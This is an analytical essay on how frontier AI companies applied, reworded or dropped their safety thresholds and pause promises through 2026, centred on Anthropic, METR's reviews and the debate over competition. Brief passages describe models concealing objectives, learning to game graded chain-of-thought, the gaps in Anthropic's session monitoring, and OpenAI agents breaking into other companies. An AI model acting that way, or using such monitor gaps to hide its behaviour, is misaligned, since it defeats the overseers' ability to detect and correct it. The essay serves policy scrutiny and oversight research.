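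Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence comes largely from tests, which a model that was good at hiding its behaviour might recognise, so the problem Bostrom called the treacherous turn remains.

Monitoring is the second line of defence. One system reads most internal users' sessions with common coding tools, and another reads a quarter of those in which the model might take consequential actions. Further filters discard most alarms, and staff read about 50 sessions a week. The filters cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests they also discarded most real alarms. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in this monitoring.

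The monitors rely on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). If the system that grades a model during training has access to this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade. Anthropic had committed internally to avoiding this but repeatedly failed, by its own estimate in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Before that estimate came out, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had put the figure at around 8% and argued that such errors would be much more dangerous in stronger systems. In another case, filters meant to keep transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

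#### Why Anthropic carried on

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay only for models past the threshold for automated research, and it judged that it had not reached that threshold. It concluded that its models could not replace its whole research staff and that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. On an internal test of diagnosing past research problems, Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thought a model able to replace the staff would score about 85%. Anthropic was less sure of its judgment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

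The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic acknowledged that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, because rivals copy its models and investors spend more when they see what is possible. It weighed this against its safety research, its support for laws such as SB 53 and its decision to delay the wide release of Mythos Preview, and concluded that continuing was worth it. Mowshowitz saw some merit in these points but said Anthropic obviously could not be objective about them. He still thought well of the report overall, because Anthropic disclosed many embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet.

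### METR's disagreement

Anthropic asked METR to review the August report, though no outside review was required. Anthropic had not concluded that a model had crossed the research threshold, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also demand a review, had not requested one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. METR had much fuller access for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

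Anthropic treats its AI R&D threshold as an early warning of runaway progress. Since version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect a week before the date the report covers, meeting the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and says AI is probably responsible for most of the increase.

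Anthropic's own position moved in the same direction. In early November it wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Few outsiders can determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Crossing the threshold would make outside review compulsory and could trigger the two promises to delay, which also depend on what competitors are doing. At the end of November, Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced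 models, a step its policy leaves largely to its own discretion.

### How much METR can check

On 15 October, Anthropic announced the arrangement that gave METR its fuller access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and METR can disclose that Anthropic has done so.

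In September, when Anthropic first promised METR the access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. These are fair points about METR's power and formal independence, but the ties did not prevent an unwelcome finding. METR's November review contradicted Anthropic on the most consequential threshold in Anthropic's policy, just as the company was preparing to sell shares. METR still cannot make Anthropic act on the disagreements it publishes.

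### The weapons threshold in November 2026

Anthropic was more confident about novel biological and chemical weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for them, which it had rewritten in May. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Despite its judgment, Anthropic put strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, and limited Mythos to organisations that apply for it.

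### Google's late report and two warnings

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. The document was short and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. Google explained that the release had been experimental, which is a weak excuse for a model that anyone could use. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outsiders had tested the model.

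In a fuller document at the end of April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which meant that a later version might reach the critical level within months. Google said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. In August 2025 it reported a similar warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which it released to paying subscribers with extra safeguards.

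By Google's account, the alert thresholds worked as intended. But in September 2025, Google reworded the levels for both cyberattacks and weapons. The cyberattack level had referred to cutting an attacker's costs by a factor of ten, and Google replaced that with "severe scale", the same undefined term it adopted for weapons. A year later, it did temporarily hold back Gemini 4 Argon.

### xAI and Meta

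xAI met the February 2025 deadline only with a draft, which covered future models and promised a revised policy within three months. It missed that date and published the final version on 20 August. In the meantime, on 9 July, it had released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a safety report. The report came out on the same day as the policy, six weeks after the model. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the release publicly, which rival companies' staff seldom do.

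Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so it kept the pledge to publish. Whether it followed the framework is harder to tell. When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it said the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks, but it described its tests for chemical and biological weapons without giving the results. Anyone can download Llama 4 and remove its safeguards, so the missing results matter more than they would for a model that stays on a company's servers.

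### Counting the cases

Since April 2025, models have reached or come near at least nine thresholds at the three leading companies: four at Anthropic, two at Google and three at OpenAI. OpenAI's three are the High levels for biology and hacking, and the Critical level that Astra reached.

In six of the nine cases, the company reworded or removed the threshold within six months of a model coming near it. These were Anthropic's two research thresholds and its threshold for novel weapons, both Google thresholds, and OpenAI's High level for biology, which OpenAI narrowed three months before it first treated a model as High. Most of the changes made the threshold vaguer or harder to reach. The other three cases were OpenAI's two hacking thresholds and the Anthropic threshold that triggered ASL-3, for which Anthropic changed the security standard instead.

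This pattern is suggestive, but some of it would occur by chance because companies revise these policies so often. Anthropic has issued a new version about every four months, so almost any event at the company falls close to a revision. A company is also likely to discover that a definition is poor when it first has to apply it. Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour the original threshold even when it seems silly, since that is the point of committing in advance.

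The companies did meet some duties that required money, candour or a few weeks' delay. Anthropic ran its weapons filters, apart from the gap for contractors, and published Risk Reports that made it look careless. OpenAI delayed some of its training. No published threshold kept a finished model off the market for good in any of the nine cases.

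## Why the wording changed: the authors' reasons and their critics' replies

The companies reworded or removed six of the nine thresholds that their models reached or approached, but the timing alone cannot show why. Some of the people who wrote the policies have explained the changes in posts and interviews, and people who feel misled have replied. Together they offer five explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is right |
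|---|---|
| Vague fears had to become rules that someone could test | Wording that gets more precise with each version |
| Milder words won over officials and sceptics | Franker language from the same people when they have nobody to win over |
| Competition made it costly to promise restraint alone | Weaker promises to stop, while cheaper duties such as reporting survive or grow |
| Experience showed that the thresholds were ambiguous | Changes soon after a company first applies a threshold, some of them making it stricter |
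| Safety language served the company's reputation | Firm promises while they cost nothing, then a quiet retreat |

Competition fits the later changes best. The need for testable rules explains much of the wording in the first versions but little of what came after. The other three reasons each explain some of the changes.

People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, especially when they have money at stake. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, works for the company and is married to its president. Some critics also have an interest in the dispute, because they had predicted for years that the companies would break their promises. Testimony is stronger evidence if it predates the dispute or embarrasses the person giving it.

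### Turning fears into rules

Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy, recalls three aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026): companies would work harder on safeguards because missing a published standard would embarrass them, governments could later require whatever practices had worked, and people would come to agree on which abilities were dangerous. All three aims needed concrete rules. Nobody can test whether a model would cause human extinction, but testers can find out whether it helps an amateur make a known pathogen.

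This explanation fits the first policies, which set fixed testing intervals and gave worked examples, but mostly not the later ones, because Google and Anthropic both removed numbers from theirs.

Karnofsky answers that the tests revealed less than he had hoped. More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk from biological weapons was high, despite a good deal of work that included a large randomised trial. He calls this state, in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, the "grey zone". He had imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

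The grey zone is a real problem, but it doesn't determine how a company should act within it. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy settled such doubts in favour of caution. Most later rewordings went the other way, so ambiguity cannot fully explain them. Chris Painter of METR also warned that giving up fixed lines could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

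### The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause

Karnofsky defends removing the 2023 pause commitment by arguing that the promise was never as firm as people thought and that keeping it would have been a mistake.

Karnofsky notes that Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy. He says he thought of the original as a "v1" and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. METR's 2023 introduction to such policies suggested an escape clause under which a developer might in some scenarios continue development if it thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had tried every other way of preventing it. Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression of an unconditional promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

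METR's suggested clause required more candour than Anthropic's current policy does. A developer that adopted it had to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that wording.

On the second point, Karnofsky says that because of the promise, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed the thresholds for the next safety level. People at Anthropic understood that level to require protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and declaring that a model had crossed one could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

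This is the most valuable testimony in his post because it is unflattering to the company. He is one of the people advising on Anthropic's policy, and he admits that the business consequences influenced its risk assessments. He treats this as a reason to remove the consequences, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company make the assessments.

Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone would have made Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" while encouraging its rivals and helping them recruit and raise money. He doesn't rule out a future pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might justify one.

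Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Kaplan denied that the revision was a U-turn. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Karnofsky, by contrast, says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the revision mainly addressed design flaws.

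These accounts are compatible, but they imply different fixes. If the thresholds were badly designed, Anthropic could have written better ones and kept the pause attached to them. Of the three reasons, only competition explains why Anthropic had to drop the pause itself.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* suggested another cause, the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic that same month to relax its limits on military use. This pressure is unlikely to explain the content of the new policy. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months. Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's demands at the time. The pressure might have affected when Anthropic announced the change, but the only evidence for that is that the two happened in the same month.

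#### What the critics say

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. In an earlier public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, and had not claimed that they would never change.

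Thomas considers the Hubinger quotation a poor example but accepts the larger point. He writes that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement.

Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable". But he also thinks that people who break promises should face consequences, and that Anthropic's staff had gained a lot from this one because it made working there respectable among people who worry about AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, thought the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he disputed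 the charge about voluntary commitments because he understood the aim as making regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise. But he thinks a company whose promise depends on its rivals should say so from the start, and he would like Anthropic to stop using the word "committed" for things it only intends to do. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz makes a good point in reply, that public anger is what enforces a voluntary promise, so a company that asks people not to be angry is asking them to stop enforcing its promises.

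Which side's reading is better depends on the version. The 2023 text had one narrow exception, for emergencies, so readers had good reason to take the promise as firm. After Anthropic added its competitor clause in October 2024, a careful reader could have seen that the promise was now conditional. Karnofsky has been more consistent than his colleagues, as Habryka acknowledges.

The silence before the change is harder to defend than the change itself. From early 2025, the person whose main job was the policy wanted to remove its best-known promise. Outsiders found this out a year later, and in the meantime some of them were presumably deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

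#### Was it about reputation?

The website The State of AI argues that existential risk was an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic because naming the danger set the company apart from its rivals. It cites Coxon, a recruit who joined for the company's safety reputation and later described the work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. This single case fits equally well whether reputation or competition explains the change in wording.

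Anthropic announced that it was retreating from its promise and accepted the bad press. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left the promise in place and ignored it when it had to act. Anthropic also paid for the weapons filters that its policy required. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, therefore went too far when he said he could recall only one case of an AI company keeping an expensive safety promise once it had to pay.

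### When the collective-action argument holds

Anthropic's argument against unilaterally stopping development works only if, by continuing, a careful developer reduces the danger from its rivals by more than the danger its own models add.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model. The total risk is just under 3%. If one developer stops, the total falls to about 2%. To cancel that gain, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 1.5%. A developer that carries on instead of stopping is therefore assuming that its presence cuts its rivals' risk by a third, from 1.5% to 1%.

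That is possible, because companies can use one another's published safety research, and Anthropic's policy did prompt others to write their own. But the argument assumes a large effect without measuring it. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere, which increases the risk. The argument is stronger for misuse, because withdrawing one model achieves little if two others give the same instructions for making a pathogen.

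Whether conditional promises work also depends on what rivals want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone might be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. If that is right, a promise of the form "we will stop if you do" could help, because each company would prefer joint restraint to a race. Karnofsky rejects this picture because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, conditional promises achieve little, and only rules that bind everyone would work. He does not expect much from Anthropic's own promises to delay, which he says are meant to signal intentions.

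On its own, the argument would justify almost any level of danger as long as a rival was nearly as dangerous. Several companies could use it at once, each believing itself to be the careful one. Williams and Freund point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning hard for regulation, and they thought it was doing too little.

They also thought a company pausing alone could have sent a credible signal and moved others to act, whereas Karnofsky expected ridicule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into other companies, and the press mostly took the decision seriously. But the break-ins were the kind of visible evidence that Karnofsky had said was missing, so the reaction doesn't show how people would respond to a pause that came before any accident.

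Anthropic has since moved in the direction Williams and Freund wanted. According to Axios, on 4 June 2026 it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic had said it gave up the promise because of the danger of stopping alone, and had admitted in February that this danger was still hypothetical. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, kept that admission.

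### From "pause" to "pace"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Gottheimer (2026), a US congressman who backed the statement, reported more than 1,300 by 4 August in a press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed. By one rough count, the signatories made up about a tenth of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

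They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request is much smaller than the 2023 pause letter's because it doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet, but this time several of the people making it run AI companies.

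In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz admired the statement's drafting. It does not spell out the existential threat, and it uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", so people could sign it while disagreeing about how great the danger was and whether it was time to act. He read a phrase about building on existing government work as a pitch to the White House. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language.

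Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the statement clause by clause. It opens with the claim that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", which he thought a strange way to describe experts who disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that escape from tests today or machines that replace humanity, so readers and signatories might understand it differently. He also called "pace" a "weasel-word". He would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

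The statement is the best evidence that people chose milder words to persuade, since an admirer and a critic agree that it was softer than it might have been. Some signatories were much blunter in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

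Alarming language may put officials off less than the drafters assumed. Bores and colleagues, the state legislators behind the American safety laws, wrote openly of models "going rogue". The British politician Darren Jones mentioned fears of "the end of humanity" when he called for a treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, which suggests they object to the cost of stopping rather than to the wording.

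"Pacing" has caught on since. OpenAI used it in the title of its August post on Astra, the state legislators asked for a common framework for it, and Amodei put it in the title of his November essay. The word is practical because it covers partial measures that rivals might agree to. But it is harder to hold a company to a promise to change its pace than to a promise to pause, because slowing down by even a twentieth would count. The July statement, unlike the 2023 letter, sets no length of time, and it names no trigger.

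### What Anthropic told investors

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle such risks when Anthropic went public.

In its securities filing of 26 October, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words,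 compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Because a company can be held liable for what it tells investors, the mention counts somewhat against the view that Anthropic talks about extinction only for effect. But shareholders also sue over risks that a company left out, which gives lawyers a reason to list everything. Anthropic also warns in the filing that models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the consequences listed there: safety incidents, regulation, and damage to Anthropic's reputation and business. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words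 on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, although a prospectus exists to inform investors.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is franker when he speaks for himself. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while Anthropic's Risk Reports rate the risks as low or very low. These assessments are compatible, because the reports cover Anthropic's present models and Amodei was talking about AI in general. Still, someone who read only the company's safety documents would get a much calmer impression than someone who listened to Amodei.

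The filing is also the best evidence that competition drove the change in wording. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic treats pacing as a job for the whole industry and does not plan to do it alone. Kaplan had told a journalist much the same in February, but the October filing was addressed to investors, who could sue if it was misleading.

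### The November statement and the antitrust suit

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the charge that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's dropped promise to pause. By their count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

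The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Their support is hard to interpret because someone who expects Anthropic to cause a catastrophe could sign, and so could someone who thinks its warnings are hypocritical nonsense. The charge of racing is difficult to deny after the securities filing. The disagreement is over whether racing is justified, a question Anthropic had already answered in its policy.

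The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced twelve days later does not fully answer the charge, because a company can keep its models from the public and still use them to build better ones. But the pause may test a prediction by Mowshowitz, who promised after the February rewrite to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a real sacrifice by pausing for a long time.

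Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development was an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

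The suit came too late to explain the policy changes of 2025 and early 2026, though lawyers may have worried about antitrust before then. The risk also gives companies a reason to direct their requests to the government, as the signatories of the pacing statement did, rather than to one another. But antitrust law mainly covers agreements between competitors, and a company that decides on its own to stop training a model has made no such agreement. If anything, the old unconditional promise was legally safer than the current one, because a promise to delay if rivals are equally careful looks more like an offer to coordinate.
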